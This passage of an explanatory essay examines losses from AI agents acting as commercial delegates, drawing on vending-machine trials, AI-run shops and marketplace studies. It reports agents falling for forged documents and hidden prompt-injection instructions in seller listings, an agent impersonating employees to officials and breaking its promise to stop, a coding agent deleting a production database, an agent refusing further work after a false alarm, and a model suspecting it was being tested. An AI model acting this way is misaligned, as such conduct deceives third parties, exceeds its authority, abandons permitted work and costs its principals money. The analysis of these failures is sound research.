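Still, there are good reasons to expect little from this kind of manager. Targets and supervision are remedies for an employee who isn't trying, which is the main problem studied in agency theory, but Claudius was trying. It didn't know what an item cost when it quoted a price, and the new stock list and compulsory research supplied that information. Seymour could insist on a 50% margin, but Claudius couldn't apply the rule without knowing what it had paid. Seymour also ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and, according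 to Anthropic, shared many of its blind spots. A sob story that persuaded one would probably persuade the other. This is a common-cause error, which several agents make together because they share a model, data or instructions. Left alone at night, the two agents sometimes drifted into exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

Anthropic credits the procedures and tools with much of the improvement, and likens them to the checklists that firms use to prevent familiar mistakes. Its staff watched the shop every day, so their judgement is informed, but they changed too many things at once to measure the effect of the procedures and tools. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, just before the unbroken run of profitable weeks, so the new model may account for a good share of the improvement. Better prompts curbed some of the discounts. Some of the tungsten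 cubes became profitable, partly because Andon Labs bought a laser engraver and could engrave them in-house. Anthropic had machines in three cities and could have given the procedures to one and the manager to another, but it kept adjusting the whole system.

People also kept stepping in when the agents made mistakes. Claudius and Seymour were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee called Mihir had become chief executive, citing a vote it had no evidence for, and Anthropic had to take back control. Claudius never had direct access to payments in this phase, so a human checked every purchase. The profits therefore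 came from agents and human supervisors working together.

### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

In November 2025, Anthropic let outsiders try both versions by putting a machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal for three weeks. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, Claudius started with $1,000 and could make purchases of up to $80 on its own. The journalist Joanna Stern stocked the shelves and wrote an account of the trial, which To Vima republished.

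The first version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, stuck to its rules while only a few people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them spent more than 140 messages convincing Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day of free goods. Another made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, accused Claudius of breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newsroom later returned the PlayStation. The console costs several times the $80 limit, so a human presumably approved it too.

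After a week Anthropic brought in the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while Claudius and Seymour refused price cuts and special orders. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who accepted it after the two discussed it, and everything was free again.

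Seymour discussed the forgery with the agent that had just been deceived by it, whereas a human manager would probably have called a member of the board. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals and limits because the accumulating conversations had filled its working memory. Anthropic's Logan Graham also said that the model had fewer guardrails than the one sold to the public. The trial is weak evidence about everyday losses, because dozens of reporters were competing to bankrupt the vending machine. But it is strong evidence that the improvements in Anthropic's own office didn't extend to determined fraud.

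### The shops of 2026

Newer models do far better in simulation. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average in Andon Labs' simulated vending business, Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. But Andon Labs' real shop and café have lost money. In each, a lead agent acts as chief executive, and other agents handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics (Fortune, 2026).

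Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a company credit card to Luna, an agent built on Claude. Luna hired two people and chose the stock. It predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU that this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*).

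Luna also sets prices and deals with customers and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Its reported errors mostly concern stock, staff and memory rather than discounts. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) relays reports that Luna kept ordering candles, and that it bought 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the bathroom, then listed them for sale. It forgot to schedule any staff for the shop's second day, Moneywise reports, and told an interviewer about a tea the shop doesn't sell. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. By then it had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026).

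Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate report that the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September. The reporter found an empty shop stocked with board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers. Not all of the $40,000 is agency loss, because even a competent, faithful delegate would have had to pay five months' rent, which comes to $37,500. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* relays from Bloomberg that Luna estimated the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. That is about $15,000 a month, half of it rent. The agency loss is whatever better stock choices and fewer wasted orders would have saved or earned, and nobody has measured it by running a similar shop under a human manager. The staff also make Luna look better than it is. One clerk calls it a "decent manager" but sometimes ignores its instructions, and it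 has repeatedly asked him to remove an electrical cover fixed to the floor, which it mistakes for a loose coaster.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which also opened in April, is run by an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for baristas and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that in about the first month the café took $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Much of the spending was on setting up. But Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and on some days it ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona ordered 120 eggs, though the café has no stove. When the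 staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, which would probably have made the eggs explode.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thinks Mona over-orders because old orders drop out of its working memory. If she is right, forgetting can produce errors that run in one direction. An agent that forgets it has bought gloves will buy them again, and no opposite mistake cancels this out. Forgetting doesn't explain the eggs, though, since Mona could have asked about a stove before ordering any.

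Mona couldn't use BankID, the digital identification that most Swedish businesses rely on, so it chose suppliers that didn't ask for it. tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI* reports that Mona signed a three-year electricity contract with one such supplier without comparing prices. It also wrote to officials in the names of Andon Labs employees, expecting them to take a real person more seriously. After a warning it promised to stop, but it soon did it again under another employee's name. A year earlier, Claudius had similarly gone back on its promise about discounts.

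Andon Labs began offering its management software, Pion, to other businesses in September 2026. According to the French report *Andon Labs lance Pion*, the company attributes the early losses of the shop and the café to rent and wages, and says that both have improved with newer models. The report also says that the vending machine was profitable by late 2025. A Russian report, *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), says that the projects running on Pion, including the vending machines, were still losing money. Both reports could be right if the shop and the café lose more than the machines earn.

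The café was still unprofitable in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the fees for running the model match or exceed the takings. Ten sales bring in little money, however, and a human manager would almost certainly have cost more than the model.

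## How do counterparties turn a delegate's mistakes into one-sided losses?

A counterparty can profit from a delegate's mistakes simply by accepting the offers that suit it and refusing the rest. It doesn't have to set out to make the delegate fail, as the journalists who emptied The Wall Street Journal's vending machine did with Claudius, or even know that it is dealing with an AI.

### How even-handed errors become overpayment

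Suppose a delegate means to bid $100 each for used desks but makes random errors. In 100 attempts, it bids $100 sixty times, $80 twenty times and $120 twenty times, so its average bid is still $100. But the seller accepts only bids of $90 or more, so the delegate buys 80 desks at an average of $105. Its invoices will show some overpayments but no purchases below $100.

In general, let *e* be the error in a bid, *b* the bid the delegate intended, and *s* the lowest price the seller accepts. The average error in completed deals is then

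E[*e* | *e* ≥ *s* − *b*]

This is above zero whenever the seller refuses some of the bids, even if *e* averages zero over all of them. For the desk, *s* − *b* is −$10, so the seller refuses the bids with −$20 slips and accepts those with +$20 slips.

Refused bids cost the principal money too. If the desk is worth $130 to him, each mistaken $120 bid costs him $20, and each mistaken $80 bid costs him the $30 he would have gained by buying at $100. Over the 100 attempts, the agency loss is $1,000, but only the $400 in overpayments appears on invoices. If the delegate can keep trying similar sellers until one accepts, the principal no longer misses deals, but the average price is still $105.

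The size of the effect depends on how close the intended bid is to the seller's minimum. A seller who would take $70 accepts all three bids, and the errors cancel out. So a delegate that aims just above the minimum, as a good bargainer should, is more exposed than one that bids generously. Haggling reduces the effect, because a real seller would probably answer $80 with a counter-offer, but hardly any seller will haggle a $120 bid down. Delegates that sell have the opposite problem, since buyers take whatever they price too low and leave the rest.

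Errors can be one-sided even in shops with fixed prices, where there are no low bids for the seller to refuse. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed AI shoppers sets of products that were identical except that one was cheaper. When the price difference was small, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheaper product about 9% of the time. Every such mistake is an overpayment, because nothing in the set costs less than the product it missed.

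### The first offer and the top row

Sellers can also gain from a delegate's habits. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which assistant agents bought for customers and other agents sold for Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras such as live music or outdoor seating. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The assistants searched, exchanged messages with businesses, received proposals and paid. The researchers scored each purchase as

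*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *P* is the price and *V* is what the order is worth to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing, in which case the customer has paid for nothing useful.

Given the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. But every model strongly favoured the proposal that arrived first, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and the third hardly ever. Bansal and colleagues put the first proposal's advantage at 10 to 30 times. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, at 60% against 13.3%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions.

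Taking the first offer does customers no harm if the later ones are no better, so these rates don't measure losses. Another test provides some evidence of loss. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that the assistants contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early proposals. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o had one of the strongest preferences for first offers and lost the least. Still, if customers' delegates favor first offers, a restaurant may earn more by replying faster than by cooking better or charging less.

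On a web page, position matters in a similar way. Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories, they generated 500 versions of the page, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. All three main models chose products in the top row more often, but they favored different columns: GPT-4.1 the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. A product that Sonnet 4 chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner was chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row.

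The researchers also worked out what a better position is worth in money. In their statistical model, a place in the top row adds β_row to a product's appeal, and appeal changes with the logarithm of the price at a rate β_price, which is negative. A seller who moves up a row can therefore multiply the price by

λ = exp(−β_row / β_price)

and be as likely to make the sale as before. For Sonnet 4 the two estimates are 1.224 and −1.623, so λ is about 2.13, a price increase of 113%. The figure is 91% for GPT-4.1 and only 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two large figures are extrapolations, because about 95% of the random price changes in the experiment were smaller than a factor of 1.8. But even a fraction of such a premium would be a serious loss for the principal.

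Allouah and colleagues found that telling the delegate to ignore position made no significant difference to Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and only partly reduced the bias of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models slightly penalized products with a "Sponsored" label, but a seller who pays for a place in the top row will usually still benefit, because the researchers estimate that the position helps more than the label hurts.

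These habits can change suddenly when a model is updated. During the study, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. When the researchers reran the test with the same catalogue, the most popular office lamp and toilet paper changed, and one fitness watch lost 25 percentage points of market share. The preview had slightly favoured products in the bottom row, while the official release clearly favoured those in the top row. An update can therefore make both a seller's knowledge of a delegate's weaknesses and the principal's earlier testing useless.

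### Deliberate exploitation

A counterparty that has noticed a weakness can provoke errors rather than wait for them. It can ask for the delegate's budget, which some buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment disclosed before paying close to that amount. It can also claim authority it doesn't have, flatter the delegate, or keep asking until the delegate gives in. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) built 50 difficult buyers for testing sales agents, drawing on transcripts of real haggling in shops and wholesale markets. Some invent personal crises, and others stall until the negotiation runs out of time.

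Human salespeople and customers have used these tactics for centuries, but prompt injection, in which a counterparty hides instructions in text that the delegate will read, is specific to AI. It can work because a language model receives its principal's mandate and the seller's web page in the same stream of text, and may mistake a sentence on the page for an instruction.

Bansal and colleagues tested both kinds of manipulation. Some businesses in their market made false claims about their credentials or popularity, or tried to scare customers away from competitors. Others hid instructions in their descriptions. Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to both. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though Gemini had some trouble with the more forceful hidden instructions. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the manipulative business. Sonnet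 4.5 was also among the models most biased toward the first offer, so a delegate that resists manipulation may still lose money by favoring whichever seller makes the first offer.

Sellers can also influence a delegate without lying. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the description of one product per category to appeal to AI buyers, without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Three quarters of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, but the largest was 23.6 points. Some of this may be harmless, since a clearer description can help a delegate find the right product. But a mouse pad whose new title drew on GPT-4.1's purchases gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 and only 2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The new title seems to have suited GPT-4.1 in particular, since a clearer title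 should have helped with both models.

### Tests from 2026

Most of the models in these two studies are now old. Research from 2026 suggests the weakness persists, though it doesn't cover the newest models.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much more a seller can charge by adding one sentence to a listing. They showed AI shoppers two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence to one of them, such as a claim that experts recommend it. They then raised that product's price until the AI chose it only half the time. Six of the sentences seemed about equally effective when the prices were equal, because the AI chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time. But the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 pair of headphones.

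Not all of that premium is a loss, because it is useful to know that 10,000 customers chose the headphones, if they really did. But one of the largest premiums came from wording alone, when one listing said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product and the other said that 1 out of 10 returns it. A competent delegate would pay nothing extra for that difference. The models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so the premiums may be smaller with current models.

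GPT-5.4, a more recent model, did poorly against a seller who begs. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), it scored 0.40 without its reasoning step on a measure of how much it gained by bargaining, while a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that the researchers had trained to negotiate scored 0.70. GPT-5.4 closed more deals (86% against 77%) but on worse terms. The comparison somewhat favours Qwen, because it had been trained on this kind of bargaining and GPT-5.4 hadn't. Claude Opus 4.8 has also shown weakness against adversarial agents.

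Pictures can also mislead delegates. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), a subtly altered product photo made every model tested, including ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, recommend the less valuable of two watches.

The platform that hosts a deal may also want something from the delegate. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) as personal agents on simulated platforms whose aims differed from the user's. The platform's requests for data and the user's own rules about consent caused more trouble than how the platform ranked the options. The benchmark measures faithfulness to the user and not just which product the agent picks, so this finding doesn't contradict the results on position. It suggests that a principal should worry about what the delegate gives away as well as what it buys. All the models did worse than a simple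 rule-based agent, and neither a checklist nor a firewall helped much.

### Is manipulability a form of incompetence?

When a seller tricks a delegate, the loss resembles incompetence loss because the delegate has no aim of its own, but it also resembles conflict loss because the seller wanted the money and can try to take more.

These losses fit the definition of incompetence better than that of disloyalty, because the competing aim is the seller's, not the delegate's or its builder's. Every seller would like a higher price, and resisting this is part of a buyer's job. If a purchasing clerk pays a forged invoice, his employer may call him careless but has no reason to call him disloyal. Bansal and colleagues likewise attribute customers' losses in their market to mistakes rather than misaligned incentives. But they instructed the assistants to serve only the customer, so this is closer to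 an assumption of the experiment than a finding.

The results with Qwen are better evidence. Training it in negotiation, without changing whom it worked for, raised its score against the begging seller from 0.15 to 0.70 and reduced how often it exceeded its price limit from 7.8% of cases to 0.2%.

It also makes sense to treat manipulation as a separate kind of loss, because its size depends on the counterparties as much as on the delegate. Suppose a trick makes a delegate pay 20% too much. If one seller in fifty uses it, the average loss is 0.4%. If every seller uses it, the loss is 20%, even though the delegate hasn't changed. A test with honest sellers would miss the problem. Many principals also use the same model, so a trick that works on one delegate will probably work on thousands.

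Tricks also create incentives that accidental errors usually don't. When a delegate bungles a bid and loses the deal, usually nobody gains, so nobody has a reason to make it happen again. A counterparty who profits from tricking a delegate has a reason to look for another trick, and the money to do it. But penalties can deter deception, because a marketplace can expel a seller who lies and a court can order a refund. They can't deter accidental errors such as misreading a minus sign.

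On balance, manipulation losses belong under incompetence loss, because the delegate's misjudgement lets them happen. But a principal should measure them separately, using counterparties that are trying to cheat, because a delegate that rarely errs with honest sellers may still err often with dishonest ones.

This classification also depends on what the delegate's builder knows and wants. A company might run both a marketplace and a shopping agent, and discover that the agent favours the top row. If the company leaves the flaw alone because sellers pay well for that row, it is now pursuing an aim that competes with its customers'. The loss then becomes a conflict loss, even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

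## Why can a few bad deals account for most of the loss?

The weaker model in Project Deal cost its principals about $2.50 an item on average, which most people could accept. But a delegate may waste a little money on nearly every deal and lose a large amount on one, and an average over a couple of hundred deals can easily miss that large loss.

Suppose a firm's delegate makes 1,000 purchases of $100 each. Ordinary slips cost $2 a purchase. On top of that, one purchase in 500 goes wrong by $5,000, perhaps because the delegate orders 51 non-returnable chairs instead of one. The expected loss per purchase is

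$2 + (1/500 × $5,000) = $2 + $10 = $12

Over 1,000 purchases, the firm can expect to lose $12,000, and about two purchases account for $10,000 of it.

The average gives little information about how the losses arise. A delegate that overpays by $12 on every purchase has the same average loss with no spread. One that overpays by $42 half the time and saves $18 the other half also loses $12 on average. Its results have a wide spread, but the firm would notice the problem within a few weeks. The losses in the example have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large losses make up much of the total.

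A heavy tail is hard to find by testing. If the firm tries the delegate on 200 purchases, the chance of seeing no disaster is (499/500)^200, or about 67%. The firm will then conclude that the delegate loses $2 a purchase. If one disaster does occur, the average for the trial jumps to $27, so no trial of this length can give the true average of $12. The firm would need about 1,500 purchases for a 95% chance of seeing even one disaster. Real cases are harder than this example, where the worst loss is known to be $5,000. In practice, the limit is whatever the delegate has the authority to spend or promise, so a spending cap would help.

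### Happy Hour

In 2025, one of Andon Labs' vending-machine agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4, launched a "Happy Hour" to increase sales, pricing everything at $1, including special orders. A customer asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck was available. The agent said yes and added the truck to an order with three tungsten cubes and a $10 bundle, for a total of $14.

Another customer, Mark, saw nothing in stock that he wanted and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A third customer, Ben, then asked for 1,000 of those credits. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have cost the shop nothing. Ben told it to do the maths correctly, and it agreed to $50,000 of credit for $1,000. Moments later it let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. After deducting $13 for his other orders, it put his balance at $48,987.

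The agent rated customers for trust and business value in every message because one of them had asked it to, and Ben scored 10 out of 10 on both. Andon Labs thinks the agent gave far more weight to these scores than to profit.

After someone asked whether Happy Hour was financially viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance. It estimated that the goods it had sold would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40. It still listed Ben's $1,000 as a major injection of cash. The agent then cancelled the Happy Hour orders.

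The cancellations stopped the largest loss, and the $493,345 figure may be unreliable because the agent that estimated it had just priced a truck at $1. Andon Labs also kept a human at the final purchasing step, so the truck would presumably never have arrived. It's less clear how much the credit cost, because Andon Labs calls it a direct loss of $49,000 but doesn't say whether Ben spent any of it or whether the agent took it back. The business could hardly have honoured it, since all seven machines together had taken in only about $14,000. A large retailer whose delegate made the same promise would have the money, and perhaps the legal duty, to pay.

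The $30,000 speaking slot at Davos is a similar case with a more reasonable price. CBS News, citing The New York Times, identifies the customer as Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco start-up, and the agent as one made by Tasklet. It doesn't say whether he paid. If he did, the slot cost him as much as 15,000 errors of $2 each. The price may not have looked wrong to the agent, because a large company might well pay $30,000 to speak at Davos, even though the purchase would be a disaster for someone who couldn't afford it.

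Most mistakes are much smaller. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investor who received 72 eggs that weren't on his shopping list. The agent had put four cartons of 18 in his cart, and he had checked out without noticing. The agent could find no note explaining why it had added them. The investor called this his first real-world consequence of an AI hallucination.

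### Why the errors can run so far

People also make expensive mistakes, but someone about to sell a truck for a dollar would normally stop. An AI delegate doesn't reliably notice that such a deal is absurd. It works from a record that includes its own earlier messages, so after several $1 sales, another one fits the pattern. Nobody has tested this explanation of Happy Hour, but Andon Labs noticed a similar effect in its agents' language, which became more grandiose as they read their own and each other's messages. In extreme cases, the agents stopped using their tools efficiently. When the staff were slow to handle some refunds, an agent acting as chief executive wrote of a nuclear payment crisis in its empire.

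A single false belief can also spoil everything that follows. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had AI agents run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. When a supplier confirmed an order, it gave an expected delivery date. The agent often assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had already arrived, but they would come later in the day, so its attempt to restock the machine failed. It could have checked again that evening, but many agents never recovered.

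In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the system had failed and that it must close the business. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to do any more work. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and concluded that a supplier had kept its $272.50. It eventually demanded $30,926.50 and gave the supplier one second to pay.

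Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main cause of these breakdowns. Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its working memory had filled up. When Backlund and Petersson varied the memory of a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, it did worse with more memory.

These are old models, but a recent one also held a single belief through a whole simulated year. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 suspected throughout that someone was testing it. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a set-up and customers' complaints for exam questions. It was right, but in a real shop the same belief would be false, and an agent that thinks its suppliers are fake may not take their invoices seriously. Fable 5.2 came 12th. It also placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices and haggled weakly, though it isn't clear that its suspicion was the reason.

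An agent stuck in a loop can turn many small payments into a large loss. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that a financial company had set to correct its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted entry, and the tool it used to handle the entry failed. The agent kept trying to fix the problem, making more than 15,000 paid requests to other software in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. Each request cost only about $3.30 on average, so a check on each payment would probably have let them all through. Churchill's account is second-hand, and he credits the case to a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. If it is accurate, the agent lost real money and also disrupted live transactions.

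A clerk who spent five minutes on each attempt would have needed 1,250 hours to do the same damage, and someone would have noticed. An AI agent can do it before anyone notices. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the customer database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that this took nine seconds. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* adds that PocketOS recovered the data two days later, so most of the damage was temporary. The agent wasn't buying anything, but a delegate with a company's bank details could act just as quickly.

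The same fault can also affect many principals at once. Suppose 1,000 customers each make one purchase, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of losing $5,000. If their delegates fail independently, about two customers will lose money, and the chance that ten or more do is roughly 1 in 20,000. If instead the delegates all run on the same model, and a bad update has a 1 in 500 chance of making them all fail together, the group usually loses nothing but occasionally loses $5 million. The expected loss and each customer's own risk are the same in both cases, but the chance of a very large total loss matters to whoever has promised to cover the losses, as American Express has for some agents' errors. Real delegates probably fall somewhere in between, since they share models but have different mandates and deal with different sellers.

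### How much one run differs from the next

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times under the same conditions. The table gives net worth at the end, counting cash and unsold stock.

| | Average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Sonnet made money in only three of its five runs. The other two ended at or below the starting $500, so the three good ones must have averaged at least $3,360. An owner who hired Sonnet because of its $2,218 average would probably have ended up with much more or much less. In its worst run, Sonnet spent only $24 of the owner's money, so nearly all of the agency loss was profit it failed to make.

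The human participant played only once, so we can't tell how much people's results vary. But the participant thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they played, whereas every model had at least one run that went wrong.

Current models' results vary less between runs. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a full year and includes suppliers who try to cheat. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 ± $1,074 over five runs, while Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 ± $2,094. Andon Labs doesn't explain the ± figures. If they are standard deviations, which measure the spread between runs, that spread was about 7% of the average for Astra and 19% for Opus 5. If they are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of the average, the spread was about 15% for Astra and 42% for Opus 5. In the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's spread must have been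 at least 60% of its average.

Variation between runs also makes models hard to compare. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports an average of $9,235 over six runs for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, about $1,950 less than for Opus 5. Opus 5's results vary enough that a gap of that size could be partly or wholly luck.

Rare large losses don't explain most of the shortfall in this benchmark. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. By that standard, Astra falls about $47,500 short in an average run, and its bad runs add little to the shortfall. The estimate may be too high, but a model can be consistent and still miss most of what it could have earned. The simulation also limits how large losses can be, because an agent that starts with $500 can't lose $50,000 of somebody else's money.

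### Counting success on every attempt

Developers often report whether a model succeeds at least once in *k* attempts, a measure known as pass@k. This is reasonable for a programmer who can try five solutions and keep the one that works. A principal whose delegate has just paid the wrong supplier can't discard the attempt. For deals, a better measure is pass^k, the chance that the delegate succeeds on every one of *k* attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the two measures are

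pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

A delegate that gets 90% of purchases right has a 99.999% chance of getting at least one of five right, but only a 59% chance of getting all five right. Visa's figure of 34.2% is comparable to the 59%, because it counts only the shopping scenarios that a model passed in all three attempts.

Pass^k also distinguishes between delegates with the same average success rate. Suppose one delegate always fails the same 10% of tasks, such as purchases in foreign currency, and always completes the rest. It succeeds on all five attempts at 90% of tasks, and its principal can avoid giving it those purchases. If a delegate instead fails 10% of the time at random, its principal can't prevent the failures by avoiding a particular kind of task.

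In the Princeton paper *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Where the models allowed it, they turned off deliberate randomness in word choice. Results still varied between runs, which they attribute to causes such as rounding errors and server load.

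To measure consistency, they take the share of runs *p* in which a model succeeds at a given task, calculate

(2*p* − 1)²

and average the result over all tasks. A model that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three out of five give only 0.04. The score measures predictability alone, so a hopeless model can do very well on it.

Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and almost not at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task. Recent models were better at stating how confident they should be overall, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at telling which of their own answers were wrong, and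 some were worse.

The results for harmful errors were better. The latest models broke far fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violations. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the chance of a violation by its average severity, the same calculation that gave $10 in the chair example. They leave the result out of their overall reliability score because an average could make an agent look safe even if it causes a catastrophe 1% of the time.

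Their severity scale, however, is too narrow to reflect the range of financial losses. It counts a minor violation as 0.25 and a serious one as 1, a ratio of four, while a $5,000 error costs 2,500 times as much as a $2 slip. Five runs of 26 tasks also give only 130 attempts, which would reveal a 1 in 500 failure only about 23% of the time. Pass^k has the same weakness. A delegate that fails once in 500 purchases succeeds on all of five attempts 99% of the time, but completes 1,000 purchases without a failure only about 14% of the time.

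### The missing loss records

Happy Hour, Davos and the $50,000 cloud bill show that very large errors happen, but not how often, because nobody has published how many deals similar agents completed without trouble. The press is also more likely to report a Cybertruck for $1 than an overpriced box of printer paper. Several of the most striking sums are promises that someone cancelled before any money moved.

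The public evidence from deployed delegates is still far too thin to estimate the tail, though card issuers, insurers and the companies that run delegates may have better records. If disasters occurred in 1 in 500 trades, Project Deal's 186 trades would probably have included none. Its participants also had only $100 each to spend. To estimate such a rate to within about 20% either way, researchers would need to see roughly 100 disasters, which means following about 50,000 purchases and recording what each one cost, including those that nobody complained about.

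## Can a record of deals show whether errors are random or directional?

A principal who can't estimate the risk of a rare disaster may still have records of hundreds of ordinary deals. With enough of them, she can work out whether her delegate's errors cancel out over time or consistently cost her money.

### Splitting the error in two

She starts by choosing a benchmark for each deal, an estimate of what a competent, faithful delegate would have obtained. It might be the price other buyers paid that week for the same laptop, or what an experienced human buyer thinks he could have got. Next she works out the shortfall. For a purchase, this is the price paid minus the benchmark price, so a positive figure is a loss and a negative one means that the delegate beat the benchmark. Take four invented purchases:

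| Item | Benchmark | Price paid | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $300 | $322 | $22 |
| Monitor | $150 | $132 | −$18 |
| Desk | $100 | $112 | $12 |
| Chair | $80 | $72 | −$8 |

The shortfalls average $2, and this average is the bias, or lean. To capture how far individual deals miss, statisticians square each shortfall, which stops gains from cancelling losses, and average the squares. The result is the mean squared error. It always splits exactly into two parts:

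mean squared error = bias² + variance

254 = 2² + 250

The variance is the average squared difference between each shortfall and the average shortfall. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about $16 here. If the delegate overpaid by exactly $2 every time, the variance would be zero and only the bias would remain. Refunding $2 on every purchase would remove the bias but leave the variance unchanged.

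Over 1,000 purchases like these, the bias would cost $2,000, while the random errors would typically add or subtract only about $500, because overpayments and bargains mostly cancel. A firm that makes thousands of small purchases should therefore worry mainly about the bias, even though the squared bias is less than 2% of the mean squared error. Someone buying one house has no later deals to offset a random overpayment.

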